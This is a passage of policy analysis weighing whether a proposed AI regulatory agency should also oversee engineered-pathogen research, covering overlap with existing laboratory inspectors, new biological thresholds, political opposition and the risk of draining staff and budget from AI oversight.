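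Engineered pathogens would be the natural second hazard for an AI agency to take on, because it would already employ biologists to test models. Those biologists could read a virology laboratory's risk assessment and would know which changes to a virus were most alarming. They would be less useful for checking air filters or staff training, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department already do at more than 200 organisations registered to handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress would have to either move those inspectors to the AI agency, disrupting a system that works, or let two sets of officials visit the same laboratories.

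An agency that covered biology as well as AI would have to write a second set of thresholds, for organisms and changes to them. Universities and medical researchers, who might not have objected to an AI agency, would oppose this one. The committees that oversee health and agriculture would want a say in its budget.

The greatest harm might be to the work on AI. If the agency had to inspect laboratories as well but got no more money, its managers would have to take staff away from AI. Congress could prevent some of this by giving each hazard its own budget and deputy head, though the agency would then be close to two separate regulators. The two parts would still share lawyers, an appeals process and a confidential reporting scheme.
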